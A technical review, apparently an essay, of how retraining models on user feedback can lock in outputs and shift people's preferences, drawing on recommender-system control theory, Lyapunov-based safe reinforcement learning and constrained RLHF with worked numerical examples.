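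Suppose there are two outputs with unrelated features, a very large K, τ = 1 and a = 0.1. Users start with no preference between the outputs, but the first policy happens to produce one of them 51% of the time. If preferences were fixed, that share would stay at 51%. With drift, users come to like the more common output slightly better and pick it slightly more often, which makes it more common still. Near the even split, its lead eventually grows by 20% a round. Its share reaches about 70% after 20 rounds and 99% after 31. If it had started at 49%, the other output would have come to dominate in the same way.

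Wei and colleagues prove a local version of this for any number of outputs. An output's gap is 1 minus the largest value of v(y) · v(y′) for any other output y′, so a large gap means no other output is similar. If the preferences start within a quarter of this gap from the output's features, and the other outputs' combined share is small enough, that share shrinks geometrically to zero. With unrelated features, τ = 1 and a very large K, a share below 12.5% is small enough, and it then falls by at least 31% each round.

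This region is a cautious estimate of the true region of attraction, since a share of 51% was enough in the example. The estimated region is much smaller when people choose between pairs of outputs and choose sharply. At τ = 5, it includes only starting points where the other outputs have a combined share of less than about 0.004%.

The theorem also requires that no other output has exactly the same features. If two wordings of an answer have identical features, users can't tell them apart, and any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. A small shift from one to the other neither grows nor dies out, so neither wording is asymptotically stable on its own.

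### How much reference data is enough?

Wei and colleagues compare two copies of the loop that start from different policies and preferences to show that reference data can remove lock-in. Their proof combines three bounds.

1. If the policies are a distance d apart, the distributions of picks are at most L_p · d apart, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)).
2. If the preferences are a distance d apart, the picks differ by at most a further L_w · d, where L_w = 2τe^(4τ).
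3. The average features that users drift towards differ by at most twice the distance between the new policies.

Picks make up only a share s of the training data, so mixing in reference data multiplies the first two effects by s. If s(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, some weighted sum of the policy difference and the preference difference shrinks by a fixed factor every round. The joint update is then a contraction, so the loop converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point. If preferences are fixed, the second effect disappears and s · L_p < 1 is enough.

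The table gives the largest synthetic share that each condition allows. The last column gives the actual limit in the two-output example when the reference data contain the two outputs in equal proportion. In that case, the loop has a single equilibrium as long as s is at most 2/(2 + τ).

| τ | L_p | Limit for fixed preferences | Limit for drifting preferences | Actual limit in the example, with drift |
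|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 13% | 12% | 95% |
| 1 | 139 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 67% |
| 5 | 970 million | 1 in 970 million | 1 in 11 billion | 29% |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails them may still converge. They are stricter than necessary partly because the proof uses a loose bound. The steps that Wei and colleagues use to derive L_p support a constant half as large, which would raise the limits for fixed preferences to 25% at τ = 0.1 and 1.4% at τ = 1. At τ = 0, where people pick at random, even the halved constant is 3, while the true factor is 1.

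The constants can be much smaller for choices between pairs. Zhao and colleagues' argument lets us replace L_p with 2, however sharply people choose. We can also reduce the second constant. A difference of d in preferences changes the lead of one output over another by at most 2τd, and the Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so the chance of picking either output changes by at most τd/2. With these constants, Wei and colleagues' proof requires only s < 1/(2 + τ). A developer could meet this condition, since it allows a synthetic share of up to about 33% at τ = 1 and 14% at τ = 5.

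Drift makes lock-in easier, and this isn't an artefact of loose bounds. With fixed preferences and a very large K, any amount of suitable reference data gives a single equilibrium. In the two-output example with drift and τ = 1, a synthetic share of 80% gives three equilibria. The even split is unstable, and whichever output gets ahead early settles at about 81%. The reference data prevent it from taking over completely.

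None of these limits depends on a, the speed at which preferences drift. Slow drift only delays the outcome, because preferences still end up wherever the policy leads them.

Reference data also provide a simpler guarantee that doesn't require contraction. The update formula implies that an output's share in every new policy is at least (1 − s) · π_data(y). If a third of the training data is reference data and a quarter of the reference data shows frogs, at least 8% of the next policy's pictures show frogs, whatever users prefer and whether or not the loop converges. This guarantee keeps the policy within a safe set, and it depends only on each new policy reproducing its training mixture.

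### The image and text experiments

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions by retraining two kinds of image model on CIFAR-10 and the small language model GPT-2 on news articles. In the main runs, τ was 5, K was effectively infinite and a was 0.01. They simulated the users and used a classifier's class probabilities as the features.

With no reference data, the initial preference decided the outcome. One image model went from about 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds when the simulated users initially liked aeroplanes, and became similarly dominated by cats when they initially liked cats. The other image model reached 58–59% aeroplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs. Over 90% of GPT-2's output was sports news by round ten when the users initially preferred sports.

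When 90% of the training data were real pictures in equal classes, the class shares stayed close to equal from either starting preference. When half were real, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%. A synthetic share of 10% is about 100 million times the theorem's limit for fixed preferences at τ = 5, so the theorem can't explain why the shares stayed close to equal in the first case. The two-output example is a better guide, since its limit at the same τ is 29%.

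These runs provide little evidence about drift, however, because at a = 0.01 at least 82% of the initial preference remains after 20 rounds. The simulated users who began by liking aeroplanes still liked them at the end. The class shares in the two runs had become similar, but the preferences had not, so the joint state had not converged. Wei and colleagues also tried a = 0.3 without reference data. Preferences first moved towards the balanced mix the model was producing, which weakened the selection, but aeroplanes still gradually became more common than the other classes.

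The real loops also moved much more slowly than the equations predict. At τ = 5, the update formula takes aeroplanes from 10% to about 94% in a single round. Wei and colleagues attribute the slower growth in the second image model partly to its pictures becoming blurry, which lowered the classifier's confidence. I suspect the short training runs (1,000 steps per round) also mattered, because they move the model only part of the way to its new training mixture. That would damp the loop, an effect the theory leaves out.

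GPT-2 departed further from the theory. When 90% of its training data was reference data split equally among four topics, at least 22.5% of its articles should have been world news, but only 12% were. Its topic shares were unequal even when it trained only on the reference data, and they fluctuated from round to round instead of settling. The guaranteed minimum share therefore fails for a model that doesn't reproduce its training mixture, and a developer would have to measure the shortfall and allow for it.

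### How much do real preferences move?

There is evidence that models change their users. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing assistants with a built-in bias shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about. They also cite a 2026 finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that help from language models systematically alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that people who create with AI produce more similar work. These findings support the direction of the preference update, but Wei and colleagues do not use them to estimate a or τ.

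Lock-in could still happen even if the effect in each round is small. In the two-output example without reference data, the lead grows by roughly √(aτ/2) a round when a is small. At τ = 1, cutting a from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the growth from 20% a round to 7%, and cutting it to 0.001 reduces the growth to 2%. At 7%, a lead doubles in about ten rounds, which could take a few days for a product that retrains several times a day.

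When the training data includes reference data, the more important quantity is how far preferences eventually move. Suppose people keep some attachment to their original tastes, so that long exposure moves them only a fraction h of the way towards the model's average output. If they start out neutral between the two outputs, the synthetic share at which lock-in becomes possible rises from 2/(2 + τ) to 2/(2 + hτ). At τ = 5, this threshold is 29% if people adapt fully and 67% if they move a fifth of the way. An experiment that measures opinions once, just after people have used a model, can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to follow the same people through months of use, with a comparison group that saw a different model, and record whether their choices levelled off.

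People may also respond in ways that a single fraction can't describe. Wei and colleagues sketch versions in which the response levels off when the model's output is far from what users like, or depends on how similar the two are. In both versions, a policy that gives only one output can still be an equilibrium when there is no reference data. The condition for contraction changes, however, and they leave its exact form open. They also sketch several groups of users whose tastes all drift towards the same model. The variety that differing tastes preserved in the earlier example might then disappear as those tastes converge, though nobody has proved when this would happen.

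## What has control theory established about recommender systems?

Recommender systems choose which articles, videos or products to show each user, usually by predicting what the user will click. The clicks become training data, and what people see can change what they like. Control theorists have studied this loop using simple models of how opinions change. They have derived conditions under which opinions settle and formulas for where they settle.

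### One reader and two kinds of news

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one reader of a news site. Each article takes a position u on some issue, either +1 (for) or −1 (against). The reader's opinion x lies between −1 and 1, and each article changes it to

xₜ₊₁ = a·x₀ + b·xₜ + c·uₜ

where x₀ is the reader's initial opinion and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability ½ + ½·x·u, so someone with an opinion of 0.6 clicks on 80% of articles in favour and 20% of those against. Articles change the opinion even without a click, since a headline can be enough. The reader's taste for agreeable news therefore affects the opinion only through the recommender.

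The recommender keeps a click rate for each position. It shows the position with the higher rate with probability 1 − q, and the other with probability q.

The reader alone is stable. Under the same sequence of articles, two readers with the same x₀ but different current opinions get closer by the factor b each round. The closed loop can still end in two different places, because early clicks affect which position takes the lead. If one position keeps the lead, the average opinion tends to

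(a·x₀ ± c(1 − 2q)) / (a + c)

with a plus sign if the leading position is +1. Take a = c = 0.15, b = 0.7, q = 0.05 and a reader who starts at 0.3. Random recommendations would bring the average opinion to 0.15, with a click rate of 50%. Personalised ones bring it to either 0.6, with 77% clicks, or −0.3, with 64%. A reader who was mildly in favour can end up mildly against.

Both outcomes are possible if |x₀| < (c/a)(1 − 2q), which is 0.9 here. The formulas assume that one position leads throughout. Some simulated readers switched early on, but the long-run averages still matched the predictions well. In the previous section's terms, long exposure moves this reader a fraction h = c/(a + c) of the way towards the recommender's average output.

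More randomness reduces the effect on opinions, but it reduces the gain in clicks even more. For a reader who starts out neutral, the shift in opinion is proportional to 1 − 2q and the gain in clicks is proportional to (1 − 2q)², so halving the shift loses three-quarters of the extra clicks.

The survey *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats diverse recommendations as a way to weaken the feedback between recommendations and opinions. In its example, opinions run from 0 to 1 and the recommender pushes each user towards the nearer end. If one recommendation in five is random instead, users who stay on their own side of the middle average 0.9 or 0.1 in the long run, which narrows the gap between the two groups but does not close it. De Pasquale and colleagues expect that ranking items by relevance while guaranteeing each viewpoint some exposure would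 give a better trade-off.

Many real recommenders are built on the assumption that users' tastes are fixed. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) study a recommender that learns under this assumption while its recommendations shift users' tastes toward the recommended items. They approximate this random process with a differential equation and find that, under certain conditions, the recommender still learns the preferences correctly. But recommenders that explore less can polarise the same preferences. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a recommender has left its users unchanged.

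### How much engagement can the objective reward?

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask what happens when a recommender plans ahead. In their model, four things pull on a user's opinion: the opinions of neighbours in the network, the user's own inner belief, the recommendation, and the user's opinions on related topics. With one user and one topic, only the inner belief and the recommendation remain. If the inner belief is 0 and both pull equally hard, the opinion changes at the rate

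dx/dt = −2x + u

Here u can be any number. The recommender minimises a cost added up over all future time, which at each moment is

−w_e·x·u + w_p·x² + w_d·(x − x_eq)² + w_u·u²

The first term rewards engagement, measured by how well the recommendation matches the opinion. The others penalise extreme opinions, departures from the opinion x_eq that the user would hold without recommendations, and strong recommendations. (For networks, a further term penalises showing neighbours different things.) The optimal recommender is certain to stabilise the opinion if

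w_e² < 4·w_u·(w_p + w_d)

The argument is short when x_eq = 0.

1. Completing the square turns the cost into w_u·(u − w_e·x/(2w_u))² + (w_p + w_d − w_e²/(4w_u))·x².
2. The condition makes the factor in front of x² positive, so every opinion other than 0 adds to the cost.
3. Recommending u = 0 lets the opinion fade at a finite total cost, so the best total is finite too.
4. If the opinion did not fade, the total would be infinite. The optimal recommender must therefore bring it to 0.

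For many users and topics, Mariano and Frasca prove a version that compares the largest engagement weight with the smallest penalties.

A small change in the weights can have a large effect. With the table's values of w_e = 6 and w_u = 1, the condition holds only if w_p + w_d exceeds 9.

| w_p + w_d | Optimal recommendation | What happens to the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 9.01 | about 0.995x | fades, at a rate of about 1 |
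| 9 | 3x | grows, at a rate of 1 |
| 8.99 | none exists | can grow while the cost falls without limit |

In a one-topic version of an example by Mariano and Frasca, the cost is (u − 3x)² when the coefficient on x² is exactly 9. Here u is the recommendation and x is the user's current opinion. Always recommending three times the current opinion keeps the cost at zero, because the engagement reward cancels the penalties, even as the opinion grows without limit.

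The condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. If w_u and w_p + w_d are both 1, it guarantees stability only for w_e below 2, although the optimal recommender in this example stabilises the opinion up to 2.5. Unlimited growth is a product of the linear model, which puts no bounds on opinions or recommendations, whereas an opinion on a real scale would stop at the end of the scale.

### Objectives with no good optimum

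A follow-up paper, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), analyzes what else can go wrong when the condition fails. Sometimes the cost has a finite lower limit that no recommender reaches. In one example, the user has a stronger inner belief, so that dx/dt = −3x + u, and the cost is (u − 2x)² − x². The more slowly the recommender lets the opinion fade, the closer the total cost gets to −x₀², where x₀ is the starting opinion. But if the opinion never fades, the total is 0. Any recommender that lets the opinion fade can therefore be improved by making it fade more slowly, so no recommender is optimal.

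Another example has ten connected users and two topics. Under the optimal recommender, differences between users on the first topic stay bounded while their average opinion grows without limit. A platform that measured polarisation only as disagreement between users would miss this failure.

The follow-up also adds a penalty w_c·(u − x)² for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. In the one-user case, the condition becomes

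w_e² < 4·w_u·(w_p + w_d) + 4·w_c·(w_u + w_p + w_d − w_e)

With w_u = 1 and w_p + w_d = 9, a large enough w_c raises the maximum permitted engagement weight, w_e, from 6 to nearly 10. No value of w_c permits w_e to reach w_u + w_p + w_d.

When the condition does hold, Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, design the recommender in two steps. They first find the best steady state and then a feedback rule that brings opinions to it. The optimal rule may need every user's opinion to choose each recommendation, so they also design rules that use only local information but perform less well.

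### A guarantee that uses live clicks

These designs assume that the platform knows everyone's opinions and the rule by which they change. The earlier *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) models a network with a recommender that doesn't need this rule, but it aims to maximise engagement. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for one that also reduces polarisation and, once running, observes only clicks.

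The recommender holds its recommendations fixed while opinions settle, then updates them in three steps. First, a neural network estimates opinions from click rates. Next, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements, estimates how each user's recommendations affect everyone's opinions. Finally, the recommender estimates how the long-run cost changes with its recommendations and adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

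The theorem bounds the average squared slope over all updates. The part of the bound due to a poor start shrinks towards zero, but the parts due to estimation errors and deliberate random variation remain. As with input-to-state stability, the size of the errors limits how close the system gets to its target.

That target is only a local optimum. Suppose the reader from the first example receives recommendations between −1 and 1 from a recommender that maximises only long-run clicks. Recommending +1 gives a click rate of 82.5% and recommending −1 gives 67.5%, and the theorem allows the recommender to settle at either. If it starts below −0.15 and takes small steps that increase long-run clicks, it settles at −1.

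It also assumes that opinions converge exponentially fast to a single steady state whenever recommendations stay fixed. The user side must therefore already be stable, and the theorem shows that the recommender preserves this stability.

The neural network requires users to report their opinions before launch. To collect these reports, Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated 500 trial periods of 100 steps each, or 50,000 steps in total, twice the 25,000 in the main test. With 15 simulated users, the version that took the network into account had a polarisation cost about 9.3% lower than the version that ignored it, and received about 1.3% more clicks.

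### How well tested is the opinion law?

All of these results depend on small, explicit models. The state in Rossi and colleagues' loop consists of five numbers: how often the recommender has shown each position, how often the reader has clicked on each, and the reader's current opinion. Mariano and Frasca's analysis requires one number per user and topic, a linear law of opinion change, and a quadratic cost that the designer chooses.

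The rules for how opinions change come from, or closely resemble, a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In it, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of other people's current opinions and the person's own initial one. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's observation that no other model of opinion dynamics has gone through a sustained series of experiments on people.

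*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes one such experiment, with 30 groups of four people and 15 issues. Participants stated how confident they would need to be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff, and distributed chips to show how much weight they had given themselves and each other. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes the model as validated for small and medium-size groups.

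These experiments concern how people influence one another. The recommender's effect on opinions was added to the model later, and its strength on a real platform has to be measured separately. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) offers a way to check the original Friedkin-Johnsen model when only yes-or-no data are available, by testing whether any version of it in a given family could have produced the data. The test can reject the model, but passing it shows only that the model is possible.

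The assumption that people click on content they agree with is also doubtful. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people sometimes engage with content because it offends or enrages them.

### What carries over to a conversational model?

A conversational model has the same feedback loop as a recommender system but few of the features the proofs rely on. Its answers vary in far more ways than a position on one issue does, its policy has billions of parameters, and its objective includes a learned reward model that changes when the developer refits it. The law describing how opinions change might transfer better than one would expect, because talking to a chatbot is more like a group discussion than scrolling through headlines is, but this is an untested guess.

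The engagement condition is still useful for seeing what RLHF leaves out. Suppose the stance of an answer follows a normal distribution with mean u and variance 1, the reference policy has mean 0, and users reward agreement in proportion to w_e·x·u. The KL divergence is then u²/2, so RLHF minimises

−w_e·x·u + (β/2)·u²

The KL penalty corresponds to the penalty on strong recommendations, with w_u = β/2. The standard objective has no penalty for changing the user, so nothing in it corresponds to w_p or w_d. The condition therefore becomes w_e² < 0, which cannot hold for any engagement reward.

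Opinions may still settle, because the condition is only sufficient. In this example, opinions follow dx/dt = −2x + u. If the developer keeps the policy at its optimum for users' current opinions, then u = (w_e/β)·x, and opinions fade as long as the engagement weight w_e is below 2β. Training the policy to maximise approval over the whole future halves the threshold for instability to β. This is because, above β, holding a user's opinion constant with u = 2x brings a positive net reward of 2(w_e − β)·x² at every moment.

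## Can Lyapunov methods from safe reinforcement learning supply the guarantee?

Most of the guarantees for recommender systems assume a known law of how opinions change. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents while limiting the harm they do, often has no known law for how the system it controls will change. Researchers in this field use Lyapunov functions either to keep a policy's expected harm below a limit or to make a machine settle at a target.

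The standard model for limiting harm is the constrained Markov decision process. It has states, actions and a transition law, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Actions earn rewards, and each state s has a harm score c(s) of zero or more. A policy is safe if the expected total harm from the starting state s₀ to the end of the episode is at most a fixed limit b. The aim is to find the safe policy with the highest expected reward. For a chatbot, an episode could be one conversation, and the total harm could be the number of harmful turns.

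### Keeping every new policy under the limit

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a policy that they know to be safe. They build a function V that is never negative, is zero once the episode ends and is at most b at the starting state. They then allow a new policy only if, in every state,

V(s) ≥ c(s) + average of V(next state)

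where the average is over the next states that the new policy would lead to. Any policy that meets this condition is safe:

1. At the start, V(s₀) is at least c(s₀) plus the average of V(s₁).
2. V(s₁) is in turn at least c(s₁) plus the average of V(s₂), so V(s₀) is at least the expected harm of the first two steps plus the average of V(s₂).
3. Repeating this until the episode ends, where V is zero, shows that V(s₀) is at least the expected total harm. Since V(s₀) is at most b, so is the harm.

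To build V, Chow and colleagues give each state an allowance a(s) and set V(s) to the expected future total of c + a under the current policy. The current policy then meets the condition with a(s) to spare, which a new policy can use. The expected total of the allowances can't exceed the unused part of the limit. Subject to that constraint, they use a linear program (an optimisation with a linear goal and linear constraints) to make the sum of the allowances over all states as large as possible.

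In a made-up example, a conversation starts out ordinary and can turn risky. Each risky turn has a cost of 1, and the limit is 1. After each ordinary turn, the conversation stays ordinary with probability 0.5, turns risky with probability 0.1 if the answer was cautious or 0.3 if it was bold, and otherwise ends. A risky conversation continues for another turn with probability 0.5. Users like bold answers, so the developer wants as many as the limit allows.

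A policy that is always cautious leads to 2 ordinary turns and 0.4 risky turns on average. Its expected harm is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 of the limit unused. Suppose we spread this equally over the 2.4 expected turns, so that each state has an allowance of 0.25. Then V is 1 in the ordinary state and 2.5 in the risky one. If a share p of ordinary answers is bold, the condition in the ordinary state is

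1 ≥ 0.5 × 1 + (0.1 + 0.2p) × 2.5

which permits p up to 0.5. That policy has an expected harm of 0.8. Rebuilding V around each new policy raises the bold share to 0.67, then 0.72, and eventually towards 0.75. The expected harm rises to 0.93, 0.98 and towards 1, but never exceeds the limit.

Without the equal split, the linear program assigns the whole allowance to the state with the fewest expected visits, which is the risky one. V is then 5 in the risky state and 1 in the ordinary state. The condition becomes 1 ≥ 1 + p, so the policy stays safe but can never give a bold answer. Chow and colleagues use equal allowances in their algorithms for large problems.

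Lyapunov methods can guarantee that if one policy is safe, the next one is too and performs at least as well. With extra regularisation, the sequence of policies also converges. The proofs assume a finite number of states and a known transition law that doesn't change.

They tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid, where an agent had to reach a destination while hitting obstacles at most five times on average. When the transition probabilities were known, their main planning method stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density. More conservative methods barely improved on the starting policy, and a method that used an adjustable penalty for hitting obstacles exceeded the limit when obstacles were dense.

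In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) extend the method to neural network policies with continuous actions, such as a robot's speed. Nobody can check the condition in infinitely many states, so one version checks its average over sampled states. Another adjusts each action just enough to meet an approximate form of the condition. Safety then holds only up to approximation errors, which can matter. In a simulated navigation task, every method they tested finished training above the harm limit. However, the version that adjusts actions later steered a real robot through 500 metres of office corridors while avoiding people and obstacles.

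### From limiting harm to reaching a target

In control theory, V is zero only at the equilibrium, and a fall in V shows that the system is getting closer to it. In Chow and colleagues' method, by contrast, V can be zero in many harmless states, and its expected fall only has to be at least as large as the harm. A chatbot that moved among harmless topics forever would satisfy this condition. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, point out that the 2018 method does not address stability. Other recent methods do address it, for machines with a known target state.

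Gill and Constantiescu train a neural network to act as the Lyapunov function, using data from the current policy and earlier ones. The training loss penalises the network when its output is negative, rises from one observed state to the next, or isn't zero at the target. A loss of zero would serve as a stability certificate. On a simulated pendulum, their function violated these conditions less often than the functions from two rival methods, but some violations remained. They also trained a simulated quadrotor, whose state consists of 13 numbers, to follow a path.

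Even a loss of zero shows only that the Lyapunov conditions hold at the sampled states. A proof has to cover every point in a region, as *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses an automated solver to verify the conditions over a whole region for a simulated magnetic levitation system, which holds an iron ball at a chosen height, but the system's state consists of only three numbers.

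Han and colleagues try to replace this exhaustive check with a statistical one. They assume the system settles into a long-run distribution of states fast enough. They then measure the average change in V, plus a small multiple of the squared distance from the target, over M runs of T steps each. If this average is far enough below zero, their theorem gives a probability of stability that rises with M and T. In simulation, their algorithm balanced a pole on a moving cart, while a standard algorithm left it oscillating.

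However, the theorem's conditions contradict each other. The changes in V over a run add up to its last value minus its first. Since V can't go below zero, its average fall per step is at most its starting value divided by T. The theorem requires a margin larger than V's highest possible value divided by T, so no data can satisfy it. With the settings Han and colleagues report, the runs would need more than 150,000 steps, but theirs had 250. The simulation results still stand, but the probability bound does not support them.

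*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) assumes more knowledge. The designer has a control Lyapunov function, which is a function V that some available controller can always reduce. Suppose that controller shrinks V to at most q times its value at each step, with q below 1. Training minimises a cost of wV per step, plus a penalty whenever V falls too slowly, with future costs discounted by a factor g per step. Let J be the lowest possible total discounted cost from the current state.

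1. The known controller never incurs the penalty, so its total cost is at most wV/(1 − gq). J is no larger.
2. The optimal policy pays at least wV in the current step, which is at least (1 − gq)J.
3. J equals the current cost plus g times the next J, so the next J is at most qJ.

J therefore shrinks at every step and is a Lyapunov function for the trained system. The proof requires training to find the exact optimum. Olkin and colleagues checked their bounds on two small systems they could solve numerically, a mass pushed along a line and a pole on a cart. They also used the method to train a humanoid robot to walk, but nobody can confirm that the robot's policy is optimal.

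Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, conclude that the main obstacle to scaling these methods is handling systems with many dimensions or a partly hidden state. They also say it is an open problem whether a certificate stays valid when the data distribution shifts. A model retrained on feedback presents all of these difficulties.

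### What would the pieces be for a retrained model?

We could treat either a single conversation or the whole series of retraining rounds as the decision process.

| | One conversation | A series of retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and dialogue so far | Policy, reward model with its data, and people's preferences |
| Action | The next answer | The developer's choice of data, KL penalty and amount of training |
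| Harm cost | Harm from that turn | Harm while that version is deployed |
| Safe start | A reference model that meets the limit | A rule such as keeping a tested model in place |
| Transition law | How users reply | How people and training respond to each version |

A guarantee for the retraining loop needs what the right-hand column lists, and Chow and colleagues' method is far from providing one. It would need a separate condition for every combination of policy, dataset and preferences. The developer can't observe the preferences directly and would have to estimate the transition law from a limited number of rounds, each starting from a different state. Even the safe start is doubtful, because an unchanged model can become more harmful if people start using it differently.

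The left-hand column is more practical, and existing research on RLHF mostly fits it. Some control methods act on an even smaller scale. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback control to adjust a model's internal activations from layer to layer while it writes an answer. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so its stability analysis doesn't cover how retraining affects them.

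### Constrained RLHF

Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains that Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. It then trains the policy to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

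Safe RLHF enforces the limit by subtracting λ times the excess cost from the reward, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains. The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. The multiplier rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

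This adjustment is itself a feedback loop, and it can overshoot. Suppose that an answer's boldness follows a normal distribution with mean u and variance 1, that the reference policy has mean 0, and that the reward and the cost both equal boldness. The best policy for a given multiplier λ then has u = (1 − λ)/β. If the limit on the average cost is 1 and the developer changes λ by η times the excess over that limit, each update multiplies the error in λ by 1 − η/β. With β = 0.1, η = 0.15 and λ starting at zero, the average cost runs 10, −3.5, 3.25, −0.13, 1.56 and eventually settles at 1. Until it settles, every second policy, starting with the first, exceeds the limit. If η is above 0.2, the swings grow instead.

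A company that retrains on live feedback deploys the intermediate policies, whereas in ordinary optimisation only the final policy matters. Safe RLHF is therefore weaker than Chow and colleagues' method, which keeps every policy in the sequence under the limit. Both methods limit an average, but theirs also uses the Lyapunov function V to bound the expected future harm from each state, while Safe RLHF has only a single average over all prompts. Safe RLHF also relies on a learned cost model, which can make the same kinds of errors as a reward model.

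*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers limit the average harm of a model's answers because training it to meet the limit on every possible answer is too hard. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove how far individual answers can exceed the limit when the average meets it. For example, if the limit on average harm is 0.1, a model can meet it while 9% of its answers have a harm of 1.1 and the rest have none.

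Later methods set stricter safety requirements. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the trained model is safe, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. But a guarantee for one trained model weakens over repeated retraining. If each of 20 rounds had an independent 5% chance of producing an unsafe model, the chance of at least one unsafe model would be 64%.

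### Staying safe during training

Entesari and Fazlyab constrain each training step instead. They keep a fixed set of prompts with safe answers and measure how much less likely each answer has become since training began. They limit the share of answers that may become less likely by more than a set amount. The safety margin is this limit minus a cautious estimate of the current share. A barrier condition, which control engineers use to keep a system inside a safe set, stops the margin from shrinking too fast. If an ordinary training step would break the condition, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies it.

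The guarantee holds for continuous-time training with exact gradients, but real training takes finite steps and estimates gradients from small batches. Under a linear approximation, one step with the experimental settings may use up the entire margin, so curvature or sampling noise can push the model over the limit.

The method was tested by fine-tuning models on data that was half harmful. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to classify sentiment, 35% of responses to harmful test prompts were harmful before fine-tuning, 55% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34% after fine-tuning with the method. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same task, the figures were 79%, 91% and 78%. The method preserves the starting model's level of safety, even when that level is poor. The safety examples are fixed, so they don't shift as the policy changes, but they also don't show how the model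 handles new kinds of requests.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to bringing the guarantee to RLHF. The state is the prompt and dialogue so far, and the safe starting policy is a fine-tuned reference model that meets every limit with some margin. People compare answers from the current policy with answers from slightly altered versions of it, and also judge whether individual answers are acceptable. These judgments take the place of a trained reward model and cost model.

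Training maximises helpfulness plus a small multiple of the logarithm of each safety margin. This logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, so training pushes the policy away from the boundary. Chen and colleagues use a cautious estimate of each margin and choose steps small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half in one step. They prove that, with high probability, every policy people see, including the altered versions, is safe. The proof also assumes that the policy can always be moved away from the limits it is close to breaking.

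They compared their method with one that adjusts a penalty on harm, first on a synthetic problem with six states and three safety limits. The penalty method broke a limit in 67–69% of its training steps, while theirs never did. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, adjusting only eight parameters. The penalty method exceeded the limit in 43.5% of steps and theirs in none, but theirs improved helpfulness less, raising it from 2.39 to 2.74, while the penalty method reached 2.94.

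The amount of feedback needed is a serious obstacle. Their settings imply about 157 million simulated judgements per run to train those eight parameters. In the theory, one term in the required number of judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters.

### When the transition law changes

Chen and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that users respond the same way and raters keep the same standards throughout training. The smallest estimated margin in their language model test was 0.025. If raters became slightly more lenient, accepting a borderline answer 50.6% of the time instead of 50%, the estimated margin would rise by about 0.025. A policy with an estimated margin of 0.025 would then actually be at the limit.

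Changes in users can break the guarantee even if the raters stay the same. In the two-state example, suppose the policy has reached a bold share of 0.72 and users come to trust it. They follow bold answers with riskier questions, so the chance that a bold answer makes the conversation risky rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Expected harm rises from 0.98 to 1.27, well over the limit, even though the policy passed every check.

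A developer could allow for this by adding a margin to Chow and colleagues' condition. If deploying a new policy changes the probability of any set of next states by at most δ, the average of V changes by at most δ times V's largest value. In the first round of the example, the margin adds 2.5δ to the right-hand side of the condition. The largest permitted bold share then falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at δ = 0.05, and to zero at δ = 0.1.

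Here δ plays much the same role as the sensitivity ε in the retraining theorem. A developer would have to measure δ on real users, since the simulated users in these experiments never change. Even with a reliable δ, the condition would only keep each new model's expected harm under the limit, and the models could still change from round to round without settling.

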